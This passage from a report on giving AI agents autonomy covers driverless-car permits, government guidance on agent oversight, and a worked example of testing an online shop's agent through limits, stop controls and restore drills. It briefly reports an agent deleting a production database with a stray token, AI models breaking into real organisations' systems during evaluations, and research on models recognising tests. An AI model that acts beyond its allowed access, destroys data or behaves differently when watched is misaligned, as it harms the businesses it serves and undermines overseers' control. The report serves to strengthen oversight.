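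Withdrawal also depends on getting a warning before the first serious injury. California collects reports of collisions, system failures, hard braking and stuck cars. A car that drives smoothly through a closed lane might not trigger any of these reports, so regulators may have to learn of it from the police, road workers or the company. Waymo's incidents provided such a warning, and so did Cruise's earlier collisions. After those collisions, in August 2023, the DMV had Cruise halve its San Francisco fleet, but it suspended the company's permits only after a woman was severely injured.

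A decision to restore permission should rest on evidence about the fault that led to the restriction. A million uneventful freeway miles would show little about construction zones if the cars met few of them. To show with 95 percent confidence that its cars enter fewer than one in 100 closures, Waymo would need them to handle about 300 varied closures in a row without a mistake. California's rules require the company to submit data on how it has corrected the problem, but they don't set a required number of closures. The return in July shows the risk of restoring service too soon, since the DMV found that cars were still entering construction zones after Waymo's corrections.

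### Whether autonomy always requires rollback

Driverless cars are a counterexample to the claim that an AI system must never have autonomy without rollback. Human drivers can't undo a crash either, so requiring rollback only of driverless cars would rule them out even if they were far safer than human drivers. The relevant comparison is with whoever would otherwise drive.

If nobody can recover from an error, r in the earlier formula is zero and the expected loss becomes n·p·(1 − g)·L. Rollback cut the expected loss in the shop example by a factor of almost 19, so without it the shop's errors would have to be almost 19 times rarer to keep the loss the same. Limits on a car's speed and location can also help make up for the lack of rollback, because they reduce L by making each mistake less harmful.

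Rollback is still worth having for the parts of driving where it is possible. For example, a company can return to older software after a bad update if it has checked that the old version is still safe. A business also cannot use driverless cars as an excuse for leaving its database without a backup, because a database can be restored fairly cheaply.

Most businesses that want an agent to take irreversible actions will struggle to match Waymo's evidence. A company whose agent sends 20 large payments a day would need about five months to observe 3,000 attempts with a person approving each one. If it found no errors, it could be 95 percent confident only that the error rate was below about one in 1,000, or one bad payment every 50 days. If one bad payment could bankrupt the company, it should keep the approval gate.

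## What governments ask for before agents get more authority

California requires a company to earn a permit before it runs a car without a driver. Governments ask much less of an organisation that wants to let a software agent act without its approval. Much of what they have published is advice, and the European Union has postponed its binding rules on human oversight until December 2027 at the earliest.

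Six cyber security agencies from five countries published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* on 1 May 2026. It gives non-binding advice to governments, industry and operators of critical infrastructure.

### More autonomy in stages, within limits the agent can't change

The six agencies recommend starting an agent with little access and adding more in phases. Operators should keep evaluating the agent and use the results to decide when to widen its scope and when to withdraw autonomy after failures. Some withdrawals should be automatic, so that an agent loses permissions as soon as it behaves unexpectedly. For example, the online shop's agent could lose the power to close accounts after closing ten in an hour, and get it back only after an employee has checked those closures.

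The agencies also want hard constraints, such as lists of forbidden actions and rules that a service's API enforces. An agent should not be able to override these constraints or change its own privileges. Software should check the agent's permissions before each action, because permissions checked only at start-up may be out of date. The agent should receive credentials for unusually powerful actions only when it needs them. If the stray token at PocketOS had expired after its original job, the agent could not have used it to delete the database.

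The agencies recommend isolating agents and keeping high-risk ones apart from the rest to limit the damage a failure can cause. Isolated agents should have no write access to logs. Otherwise, an agent could erase the record staff need to work out what it did and what to reverse.

### Who decides when a person must approve

The agencies advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. A person should approve any action where an error would have serious consequences, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. Requests to delete logs should wait until someone has reviewed them.

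System designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval, because an agent that misjudges an action will often misjudge whether to ask about it. PocketOS's agent guessed that its deletion would affect only the staging copy, so it would have seen little reason to ask for approval.

It is less clear how this rule applies when a second model reviews the agent's actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, people write the rules, but a classifier decides whether an action breaks them. The agencies accept some automatic review. They suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. A company could follow this advice by using auto mode for ordinary commands and adding a fixed rule that a person must approve every database deletion, so that no model decides whether a deletion needs approval.

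### Prerequisites that leave out undo

In their conclusion, the agencies call governance, accountability, monitoring and human oversight "essential prerequisites". They then advise organisations to put resilience, reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency until security practices mature. An organisation that follows this advice would choose a reversible design over a faster one. But the agencies don't list reversibility as a prerequisite or say that an organisation must be able to reverse an agent's actions before deploying the agent.

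Their appendix of prerequisites lists measures such as strong authentication, minimum access, expiring credentials, a sandboxed environment and threat modelling. It also tells organisations to plan their response to incidents and test it regularly. Such a test could include restoring a deleted database, but the appendix doesn't mention backups, restore drills or reversing an agent's actions either.

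The recommendation on "rollback mechanisms" is about returning the agent to an earlier version, not undoing its actions. Another recommendation is for reversibility after a task, but it appears in a section mainly for the developers who design agents. The section for operators, who usually control the backups, includes no recommendation to restore anything.

If PocketOS had met every prerequisite in the appendix, narrow, expiring credentials would probably have prevented the deletion. But if a deletion had still happened, none of the prerequisites would have guaranteed the company a recent backup it could access.

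### Australia's standard for government agencies

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government*, announced on 4 June 2026, uses firmer language. Government agencies "must" give each agent its own identity and limited access, build in fail-safes, and make a person accountable for the agent's decisions. The addendum's notes on oversight call for documented escalation paths and a way for people to intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions.

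These requirements are weaker than they look. Australia's policy on AI in government binds most federal bodies, with exceptions for defence and intelligence, according to the APS Academy's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government*. But the Digital Transformation Agency's *Preparedness and operations* says the policy only "strongly recommends" the technical standard. The addendum's introduction says agencies using AI agents "are expected to apply" it. So an agency that adopts the standard has to meet the "must" criteria, but it can probably decline to adopt the standard.

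An agency that adopts the Digital Transformation Agency's standard may still not have to provide rollback. The standard requires agencies to embed fail-safes, and its notes give automatic rollbacks, redundant checks and alerts as examples. The Digital Transformation Agency says these notes are not mandatory unless it specifies otherwise. An agency could therefore argue that an alert is enough, although an alert can't restore a deleted record.

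Some of the descriptive text describes stronger safeguards than the criteria require. The Digital Transformation Agency describes agents' tasks as ones that "can be rolled back", but says on the same page that a person must approve mass notifications first. Nobody can roll back a notification that people have already read. The addendum's introduction also describes kill switches and rollback to "restore the last known safe state" when an agency shuts a system down, but the criterion for shutdown covers only stopping agents and securely removing their data, tools and logs.

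The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 36*, a separate section of the main technical standard, covers rollback. It too concerns the software, and recommends returning to the last stable version after a failure.

The required tests are also mostly about limits. Agencies must evaluate whether agents stay within their constraints and access controls, and the notes suggest checking how well the agents' tools recover from faults. The Digital Transformation Agency lists no test of reversing an agent's actions and sets no pass mark. Its closest equivalent to a condition for giving an agent more authority is that an agency must not go beyond early design or experiments until it has assessed its data quality, governance and security as fit for the agent's level of autonomy, but each agency decides what counts as fit.

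### Singapore's voluntary framework

Singapore launched its framework for AI agents on 22 January 2026, according to the digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). The framework is for any organisation that deploys agents, including those that buy them from a supplier. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

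The current version of the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology and media regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), treats reversibility as one of several factors that determine how risky a use is. IMDA recommends requiring human approval for irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. For other limits, it prefers access controls to written instructions. If the approval system fails or nobody is available to approve an action, the default should be to refuse it.

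IMDA also suggests checking on the people who approve an agent's actions by tracking how often they reject or change its proposals and how long they take. This addresses the inattention that Anthropic found among its testers. A very low rejection rate or very quick answers may mean that approvers have stopped reading the proposals, but a low rejection rate may also mean that the agent seldom proposes anything worth rejecting. Planting a few harmless test requests that staff ought to refuse would give clearer evidence.

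Before deployment, organisations should test whether an agent completes its tasks, follows policy, uses the right tools and copes with errors. In one example from the framework, the consultancy Knovel Engineering tested a limit by logging in to a property company's agent with restricted accounts and trying, over several turns of conversation, to obtain data those accounts should not see. IMDA lists no equivalent test for undoing an agent's actions, such as letting the agent make a mistake and then trying to reverse it.

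That omission matters for one of IMDA's own case studies. Dayos, a business software company, sorts requests to its IT support agent into three tiers:

| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act once the user confirms, with no engineer involved |
| 2: moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Corrections to links between systems | Diagnose the problem, then wait for an engineer's approval |
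| 3: high severity, hard to reverse | 10% | Production releases, security changes | Nothing |

Dayos has a reviewer periodically audit only a sample of first-tier requests, reasoning that staff can reverse any error without lasting damage. But if the agent resets a password for an impostor, the impostor can confirm the request and copy private files before the audit. Staff can withdraw the access, but the impostor will still know what the files said. Waghmare and Sufi would put any change to access rights in their second-strictest class.

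MSD, a drug company with 75,000 employees, assigns its agents to five levels of autonomy and was building software to enforce policy on their actions before it would allow the highest levels. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, rolled out coding agents in phases, starting with only its own staff and low-risk systems and allowing no connections through the Model Context Protocol. Meanwhile, it built central logging and tested its safeguards by attacking them. By mid-2026 it was starting to extend the agents to other public agencies.

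These are the organisations' own accounts, and none of the three organisations says how often its agents made mistakes. The accounts show that staged autonomy is practical, but not that the stages prevented harm.

### Oversight and stop controls in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes legal duties on the companies that supply high-risk AI systems and the organisations that use them. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for malfunctions, and guard against trusting it too much. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar control.

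Reversing an output doesn't always reverse its effects. If a hiring system ranks an applicant last, a recruiter can change the ranking before anyone acts on it. If an agent has already emailed the rejection, changing the ranking won't recall the message, and the applicant may have accepted another job. A stop control can't undo completed actions either. The Act requires oversight and a way to stop the system, but not a general ability to restore whatever an agent has changed.

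It has stricter requirements for records and tests. Suppliers must prepare technical documentation, build in automatic logging, and test the system against measures and thresholds they set beforehand. Organisations that use the system must assign trained people with the authority to oversee it, and must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

None of these duties applies yet to high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that on 24 July 2026 the EU published a regulation amending the Act. Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. These systems include those used for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. For high-risk AI built into products, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August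 2028, according to VdA.

Even then, many business agents will fall outside the high-risk rules. An agent that ranks job applicants is likely to be covered, while a coding agent that maintains a car rental firm's database probably isn't, even though it can put the firm out of business.

| Document | Who has to follow it | Main records and tests | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six agencies' guidance | Nobody | Logs, evaluations at several levels of autonomy, tested incident response | Published as advice |
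| Australian addendum | Government agencies that adopt the technical standard | Named accountability, escalation paths, tests of constraints and access | Published, with adoption strongly recommended |
| Singapore's framework | Nobody, although general legal liability remains | Logs, tests of tasks and tool use, audits of human approval | Published and voluntary |
| EU AI Act's high-risk rules | Suppliers and users of high-risk systems | Technical documentation, logs, tests against preset thresholds | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |

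The trading rules in the United States and Europe, by contrast, are already binding.

### Whether agents should do only low-risk work

The six agencies say organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". A few paragraphs earlier, they write that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, and support "mission-critical capabilities". They also recommend approval procedures for high-stakes actions, which an organisation would have little need for if its agents never took such actions.

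The agencies' conclusion is less strict. They tell organisations to begin with low-risk tasks and expand gradually, which suggests that riskier work may follow. The two statements are compatible if the agent gains autonomy only within low-risk work, for example by sorting support requests without approval after a period of supervision. But the agencies don't say whether an agent can ever qualify for riskier work.

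Terminal 3, a data privacy company in IMDA's case studies, already uses an agent to prepare and pay its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director decides which records the agent may use and sets limits on expense claims and the total bank transfer. A secure computing environment outside the agent checks every action against these limits and blocks any that exceed them. The agent never sees salaries or bank details.

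This hard limit is more useful to a payroll department than advice not to use an agent, but it can't catch every error. If the agent approves an invalid expense claim within the limits, the payment goes through, and the company may have to ask the employee to return the money. Terminal 3 sells privacy technology, so it has a commercial interest in presenting the system as safe.

The agencies could reply that common use doesn't make a practice safe, and the deleted databases are evidence for this. A cautious default is also reasonable for a defence ministry, where a mistake could kill people. The advice is weaker on choosing tasks, because an agent with a low-risk task isn't necessarily low-risk. PocketOS's agent had a routine task, but its access made it dangerous. An organisation should therefore judge the risk by the worst action the agent's access allows, as well as by its task. This makes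 the agencies' advice on minimum access more useful than their advice on choosing tasks.

### Why no government gives a number

None of the four documents specifies how well an agent must perform before it gets more autonomy, or after how many failures it should lose autonomy. The six agencies recommend "continuous evaluation" to decide when to expand an agent's scope, but give no error rate, number of trials or length of supervision. IMDA suggests a gradual rollout and leaves each organisation to judge whether the remaining risk is tolerable. The EU requires thresholds for testing high-risk systems but lets suppliers choose them.

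The best defence of not giving a number is that risks differ too much for one number to suit every use. The Digital Transformation Agency similarly says that different uses need different levels of control. Suppose two companies each accept an average loss of $50 a day from an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day. The first company's agent sorts support requests, and each error costs $5 in staff time, so it can make ten errors a day, or 1 percent of its actions. The second company's agent sends payments, and each error costs $5,000, so it can make only one error every 100 days, or one in 100,000 actions.

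If every agent were held to a maximum error rate of 1 percent, the payment agent could lose $50,000 a day. A limit of one in 100,000 would be absurd for the sorting agent, since the company would have to spend ten months checking about 300,000 requests without finding an error to be 95 percent confident that the agent met it. An official number can also give false reassurance, as California's 50,000 test miles would if the state asked for nothing else.

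This argument rules out a single number for everyone, but each organisation should still set its own. Governments could require each organisation to write down, before a trial begins, the error rate it will accept, how many cases it will check, which recovery it will rehearse, and which failures will put the agent back under supervision. The sorting company and the payment company would write very different rules. Each would find it harder to lower its standard after a disappointing trial, and an auditor could check whether it had followed its rules.

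## A worked example of testing an agent for unattended work

The online shop's customer-account agent currently needs approval for every action. It proposes about 1,000 actions a day, and one employee spends the whole day approving them. The shop wants the agent to take 10,000 actions a day unattended. The shop, its figures and its test results are invented, but its methods come from published practice in backups, disaster drills and fault injection.

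The manager starts by listing what the agent can do. Each action gets a limit, a recovery method, an undo window, a test, and an owner, who is the employee responsible for reversing mistakes.

| Action | Limit | Recovery | Undo window | Owner | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a customer or order record | Orders not yet dispatched | Put back the old value if nobody has changed it since | At least 4 hours before dispatch | Warehouse manager | Reverse a wrong address before the courier comes |
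| Pay a refund | $100 each, 40 an hour | Cancel it before the money leaves | 24 hours | Finance manager | Cancel a refund and check the payment company's records |
| Close a duplicate account | No open orders, 10 an hour | Reopen it | 7 days | Customer service manager | Reopen it after the customer's other account has changed |
| Send a message | Fixed templates, address on file | Cancel it, or send a correction | 10 minutes | Customer service manager | Cancel a waiting message |
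| Erase data or change backups | No permission | Restore from a copy the agent can't reach | 30 days | IT manager | Attempt it with the agent's login |

Some of these undo windows exist only because the shop delays the action. Money that has reached a customer's card is hard to get back, so the shop holds every refund for 24 hours before paying it, and customers wait a day longer. The ten-minute delay on messages bothers nobody, but it helps only if someone spots a mistake within those ten minutes.

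The shop doesn't want the agent to erase data at all. That row is there because a list of intended actions would have left out the deletion at PocketOS.

### One entry in the recovery document

Each action has a longer entry in a recovery document, which tells staff how to reverse it. This is the entry for closing accounts before any testing:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Close an account that duplicates another, and move its loyalty points to the account that stays open |
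| Limit | The database refuses if the account has an open order, or after ten closures in an hour |
| Saved beforehand | Both accounts in full, where the agent's login can't reach them. If saving fails, the closure doesn't go ahead |
| Recovery steps | Stop further closures. Reopen the account. Move its points back. Keep every order, payment and edit made since the closure |
| Final check | A second employee compares both accounts with the saved copies and with the list of later changes |
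| Undo window | 7 days, after which the shop erases the closed account |
| How staff find mistakes | Customer complaints, and a weekly review of 20 closures |
| Time allowed | 30 minutes from the first report |
| What nobody can undo | The time a customer spent locked out, and any offer that expired meanwhile |
| Owner | Customer service manager, or the finance manager at night and on weekends |
| Current authority | A person approves every closure |
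| Test again after | Any change to the model, the account database, the closing tool or the agent's login |

Waghmare and Sufi would put this action in class R3 because it cuts off a customer's access, and they would have a person approve it every time. The shop is testing whether good recovery can justify an exception.

### Testing the limits without the model

The testers first check each limit with requests it should block and requests it should allow. A script sends these requests with the agent's login, using dummy customers. It tries refunds of $99, $100 and $101, then 41 small refunds within an hour, and then tries to close two accounts, one with an open order and one without. The testers check the results in the payment and account records, because the agent's own log may be wrong.

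The test needs permitted requests because a limit that blocked everything would pass a test of forbidden requests alone. The shop finds that the $100 ceiling is too loose, because it applies to each request separately and the agent can refund a $60 lamp twice. The rule about open orders is too strict, because it also counts cancelled orders and so blocks many ordinary closures. If the shop had missed this second fault, someone might later have given the agent wider permissions to stop its constant failures.

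The testers also switch off the program that checks the limits, after which every request should fail. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) tested software that carries out agents' tool calls. When a request had invalid authorisation, a version designed to proceed anyway let the action through in all 100 trials. Versions designed to refuse such requests blocked the action every time, and the simplest of them was no slower.

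The script leaves out the model because if an agent is asked to break a rule and declines, the test shows how the model behaves but not whether the limit works. A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models records of conversations and tasks and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Within each family of closed models, the newest scored highest.

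That result shows that models can recognise tests when asked, not that they behave differently when they do. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) separates these questions and warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead if they don't specify which kind of awareness they measure. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that designing tests that represent a model's behaviour in real use is still an open research problem. The shop can avoid this problem for its hard limits, because the database rejects a deletion whether or not the model identifies the situation as a test.

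### Finding out what the agent can reach

The agent's official tools may be safe while its credentials allow much more. To check, a tester opens a command line on the agent's computer, using the agent's login and network connection. The tester tries to reach the payroll system, the backups, the payment company and an outside website, and searches every file the agent can read for passwords and access tokens.

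This test reveals a serious gap. The refund tool enforces the $100 limit, but a program can bypass it by sending the agent's token straight to the payment company, which has no limit. The shop moves the token to a gateway that applies the limit to every request, so the agent no longer holds the token.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a misconfiguration connected supposedly isolated tests to the internet, and that AI models then broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic said several measures could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, including carefully checking every route to the internet beforehand.

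A separate test environment would be safer for the shop's own checks, but its permissions may differ from the live system's. *Weathering the Unexpected*, a Communications of the ACM article on Google's yearly disaster drills, warns that such environments can differ significantly from production. Google also requires a plan for reversing each test if it goes wrong. The shop therefore checks its live systems, but attempts deletions only on dummy records, after writing down how to restore them.

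### Stopping the agent in the middle of an action

The stop test starts when an employee reports a problem and ends with the last change in the shop's records. Ending it when the control panel displays "stopped" would miss any actions still waiting in a queue.

The first attempt to stop the agent takes nine minutes. Staff need five minutes to find someone with permission to stop it, that person needs one minute to do so, and queued actions continue for another three. The agent takes 10,000 actions a day, or about seven a minute, so it could make about 60 more changes in those nine minutes. The shop lets every customer service employee use the stop control, and changes it to block the agent's login and empty the queue. The second attempt takes one minute.

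The shop runs the test at night, without the manager. Google similarly keeps key people out of some drills to see whether everyone else can cope. In its first drill, only one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call. More than 100 people did so the next time, and Google discovered that the line could hold only 40 callers.

Stopping an agent can leave an action half finished. If the connection fails just after the payment company accepts a refund, the agent has no confirmation that the refund went through. Trying again could refund the customer twice, and assuming success could leave the customer unpaid.

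Xu compared several versions of the software under faults like this. The most complete version kept a lasting record of every action, gave each action a fixed reference number, and checked with the receiving system after a crash. In 200 trials involving a crash or a repeated request, it never carried out an action twice, while each of the simpler versions did so 117 times.

Preventing duplicates did not guarantee recovery. When Xu turned off the check that runs after a crash, no action happened twice, but in all 100 trials where the crash came just after the action, the software could not determine whether the action had happened. The full protection processed actions at about one-seventh the speed of the least protected version, and it left 75 of 100 actions unresolved when it couldn't save its evidence. The slower speed probably wouldn't matter to a shop whose agent takes seven actions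 a minute.

Xu used a small database on a single machine, so these rates don't predict what would happen with a real payment company. The shop can still copy the method by cutting the connection at the worst moment, restarting the agent, and asking the payment company how many refunds it received.

This is a form of chaos engineering, the practice of deliberately causing failures to see how a system responds. The practice began at Netflix, and *ReliabilityBench* (2026) applies it to AI agents. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) describes a program that makes an agent's tools return wrong information, late replies or badly structured data. The shop adds one such fault, in which a tool reports that a refund succeeded when it never happened. Its nightly comparison of refunds paid with refunds requested should catch this even if the agent doesn't.

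### Why a backup needs a restore drill

On 31 January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, tried to clear a standby database and ran the command on the main one instead. The engineer stopped it within a second or two of noticing, but it had already removed about 300 GB. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes what staff found when they looked for a copy:

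| Possible source | What staff found |
|---|---|
| Daily database export | No files, because the export program was the wrong version for the database and kept failing |
| Standby database | Already wiped, as part of an attempt to repair it |
| Daily disk snapshots from the hosting company | Never switched on for the database servers |
| Snapshots for the testing environment | One about six hours old, which an engineer happened to have made that day |

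The failed exports had triggered warning e-mails, but the receiving mail server had rejected them. Staff restored the data from the six-hour-old snapshot, and copying it back took about 18 hours because it was on slow disks. The process that copied data to the testing environment had removed webhooks, the settings that notify other software of changes, so staff had to recover those separately. GitLab permanently lost about six hours of changes, which it estimates affected 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new accounts.

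A person made the mistake, but an agent with the same access could have made it too. One restore drill would have revealed the missing exports and shown how long the alternative took. GitLab says nobody regularly tested the backups because nobody was responsible for them. Afterwards, it began assigning an owner, monitoring its backups and automating recovery tests.

Gmail lost a significant amount of user data in February 2011. According to Google's *Data Integrity*, staff had already simulated restoring e-mail from tape many times, so they could estimate how long the real restoration would take. They recovered more than 99 percent of the data within the estimated time.

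Google recommends continuously testing the whole recovery process, with an alarm that goes off when an expected sign of success is missing. Such an alarm would have worked at GitLab, where the warnings depended on e-mails that nobody received. The shop's alarm goes off if no test restoration has succeeded by 6 a.m.

NIST, the US government's standards institute, also distinguishes between discussing recovery and doing it. Its *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* accepts a tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through an emergency, for systems whose failure would do little harm. Exercises for more important systems should include restoring data from a backup, and those for the most important should include a full recovery to a known state. NIST reserves the word "test" for measuring whether a system works in conditions as close as possible to normal operation. In a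 tabletop exercise, GitLab's staff might well have wrongly concluded that the company had several good backups.

### A drill that keeps later changes

The shop's drill for closed accounts uses two dummy customers, a mother and daughter who share an address. The agent mistakes the daughter's account for a duplicate, closes it and moves her 300 loyalty points to her mother's account, which already has 500. The mother then buys a lamp and earns 40 points, which gives her 840.

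If staff copy back both saved accounts, the mother returns to 500 points and her new purchase disappears. The correct recovery subtracts 300 points, leaving her with 540, and keeps the purchase. The testers therefore check that all the agent's changes are undone and all other people's changes remain.

In a harder version, the mother spends 640 points before anyone notices the mistake, leaving only 200. Staff can't take back 300 points, so the shop adds a rule to the recovery document that it will cover the missing 100 itself. Google warns that restoring older data is harder because staff usually have to merge it with newer data. The shop runs the drill on mistakes that are an hour, a day and a month old.

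After each drill, staff remove the dummy customers and their orders. Leftover test data once cost Knight Capital nearly $7.5 million.

### Planting errors to measure detection

Staff also have to discover a mistake before its undo window ends. To measure how long this takes, the finance manager secretly arranges for 60 dummy accounts to be wrongly closed over a month, including some on Friday evenings, and records when staff discover each mistake.

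| Time since the closure | Mistakes found, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 18 |
| 7 days | 42 |
| 30 days | 54 |
| 60 days | 57 |

With a seven-day window, staff could reverse at most 70 percent of these mistakes, even if every restoration worked. If the agent's other errors were equally hard to notice, the expected loss at the planned volume would be more than $15,000 a day under the earlier formula.

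The shop could keep closed accounts for longer. Google lists 15, 30, 45 and 60 days as common choices and says that most problems with lost or damaged data are noticed within 60 days. A 60-day window would let staff catch 95 percent of the planted mistakes, but the expected loss would still be $2,690 a day. Keeping data indefinitely would cost more and could break a promise to erase it when customers ask.

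Finding mistakes sooner is more useful. Gmail runs automatic checks on its data, most of them daily, and its developers expect to learn of inconsistencies within 24 hours. The shop adds a nightly program that flags any account closed without good evidence that it was a duplicate, such as a shared e-mail address. It also adds similar checks for refunds and record changes, and extends the window for closed accounts to 30 days.

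The finance manager then plants 60 new errors across all the reversible actions. Some are of kinds the checks' designers have not seen, because otherwise the test would show only that the checks catch errors they expected. Staff notice and correctly reverse all 60 within their undo windows.

Dummy customers don't complain, so this test may underestimate how quickly staff would learn of a real mistake. But the shop shouldn't rely on complaints, because a customer who buys a lamp every two years may take that long to discover that their account is closed.

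### Calculating how many drills are enough

The shop will accept an expected loss of $500 a day. At 10,000 actions a day and one error in 1,000, the agent makes ten errors. Guardrails block 90 percent of them, so one gets through. Reversing it costs $200. If recovery fails, the shop assumes a loss of $50,000, its estimate for a hotel's large order going to the wrong city. If f is the share of recoveries that fail, the budget requires:

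200·(1 − f) + 50,000·f ≤ 500

f ≤ 300 / 49,800 ≈ 0.006

Recovery may therefore fail at most 0.6 percent of the time, or about once in 166 attempts.

The shop can test this with the rule of three. If N trials produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/N with 95 percent confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided they have treated more than 30 patients. The rule works because, at a failure rate of f, the chance of N successes in a row is (1 − f)^N, which falls to about 5 percent when N·f is 3. To show that the failure rate is below 0.6 percent, the shop therefore needs about 500 drills without a failure.

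Each drill has to run from the planted error to the corrected record. Testing the three stages separately (noticing the error, finding an intact copy and restoring it) would take longer. To keep the total failure rate below 0.6 percent, the shop would have to show that each stage fails less than 0.2 percent of the time, which takes 1,500 flawless trials per stage. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several of these limits also makes the result more pessimistic than the 95 percent confidence level suggests.

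### What the 500 drills assume

O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, explains that the rule of three requires independent trials with a constant chance of failure. Running the same script 500 times in one night would not meet that requirement, because a single hidden fault could affect every run or none. The shop has to vary the action, the day, the staff on duty and the changes other people make after the error. The result also stops applying if the system changes, as GitLab's did when the export program no longer matched the database.

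The calculation also assumes the other figures are correct. If the agent makes 1.4 errors per 1,000 actions instead of one, the shop needs about 950 flawless drills. At 2.5 errors per 1,000, the cost of successful recoveries alone uses up the whole $500, so no number of drills would be enough. The formula leaves out messages, which nobody can recall once the ten minutes are up. The shop budgets for those separately and uses fixed templates to keep the cost of each mistake low.

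A good system can fail this test. If recovery failed 0.1 percent of the time, a sixth of the allowed rate, the shop would still have a 39 percent chance of seeing at least one failure in 500 drills. The shop could instead plan 790 drills and allow one failure, and the same system would pass about 81 percent of the time. The shop has to choose the plan before it starts. If it restarted the count after each failure without fixing anything, it would eventually get 500 successes in a row by luck.

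One objection is that 500 drills is too cautious, because the figure is based on the highest plausible failure rate instead of the most likely one. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that using such upper limits in later decisions can backfire, and recommends drawing on existing knowledge of the risk. If the shop initially treated every failure rate as equally likely, 164 flawless drills would bring its expected loss within the budget. Another common starting assumption, which favours very low and very high rates, would require only 82. Neither assumption uses knowledge of the shop's backups, so the shop has little basis for choosing between them.

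Even a shop that meets the budget exactly would lose $50,000 about twice a year. If it couldn't survive those losses, it would need to limit the size of each one, no matter how many drills it had passed.

### Cheaper ways to meet the budget

If each drill costs $200 in staff time, 500 drills cost $100,000. Automation could make them cheaper, but changing what the agent may do could save more:

| Change | Failures allowed | Flawless drills needed |
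|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 500 |
| Guardrails block 95 percent of errors | 1.6% | 187 |
| No error can cost more than $10,000 | 3.1% | 98 |
| No error can cost more than $5,000 | 6.25% | 48 |
| The agent takes 1,000 actions a day | 9.6% | 32 |

Better guardrails help, but the shop would need separate tests to prove that they block 95 percent of errors. It is easier to check a cap that stops the agent from changing any order or account worth more than $5,000 and sends those requests to an employee. The cap works only if the value of the order or account reflects the loss an error would cause. A mistake with a $300 wedding order, for example, might cost the shop more than $5,000 in bad publicity.

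With the cap, the shop needs 48 flawless drills, and it has already completed 60. The rule of three puts the failure rate below 5 percent, so the expected loss is at most 0.95 × $200 + 0.05 × $5,000 = $440 a day. The shop can let the agent work unattended if its other estimates are right.

Without a cap, the shop could expand in stages, as the six cyber security agencies advise. After 32 flawless drills, the budget would cover 1,000 unattended actions a day. After 100 drills it would cover about 2,950, after 250 about 6,250, and after 500 the full 10,000. The shop would get some benefit from the agent while still testing recovery.

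### Demotion and retesting

The shop writes its rules for withdrawing autonomy before the unattended work begins, so that nobody has to argue about them during an incident:

- If staff can't reverse a mistake, that type of action needs approval again from the same day.
- If a limit allows a forbidden request, or the 6 a.m. alarm reports no successful restoration, every action needs approval until someone has fixed the cause.
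- If staff find 14 or more errors in a week that got past the guardrails, the agent returns to 1,000 actions a day with approval.

The shop expects about seven such errors a week. If the error rate has not changed, the weekly count will reach 14 and trigger the rule by chance about once in 78 weeks. If the rate has doubled, the rule has a better than even chance of triggering in any given week. The rule depends on staff finding the errors, so the finance manager keeps planting a few each month to check that they do.

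Any employee may demote the agent, but restoring its authority requires approval from both the action's owner and the manager, as well as a passed test. Google has a similar rule for its disaster drills. A team may skip a drill if it knows its service would fail and says so, but not because it expects the service to pass.

NIST recommends repeating tests and exercises periodically and after system changes. The shop doesn't repeat everything after each change:

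| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New version of the model | Error rate with approval, planted errors |
| New or changed tool | Its limits, what it can reach, interrupted actions, and restore drills for its actions |
| New login or permission | Limits, and what the login can reach |
| Database or backup upgrade | Restore drills and the backup alarm |
| New staff on call | Stop control |

A new model doesn't affect whether a backup works, so the restoration results still stand. But the new model may make different mistakes, including some that staff are slower to notice, so an employee must approve each of its first 3,000 actions, which takes about three days. At the old error rate, the employee should find about three errors. If the employee finds eight or more, which would happen by chance only about 1 percent of the time at that rate, the shop keeps the old model and investigates.

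The shop can do this only if it knows when the model changes. Its contract with the supplier should let it stay on a fixed version until it has tested the new one. If the supplier replaces the model without warning, the agent goes back to working with approval.
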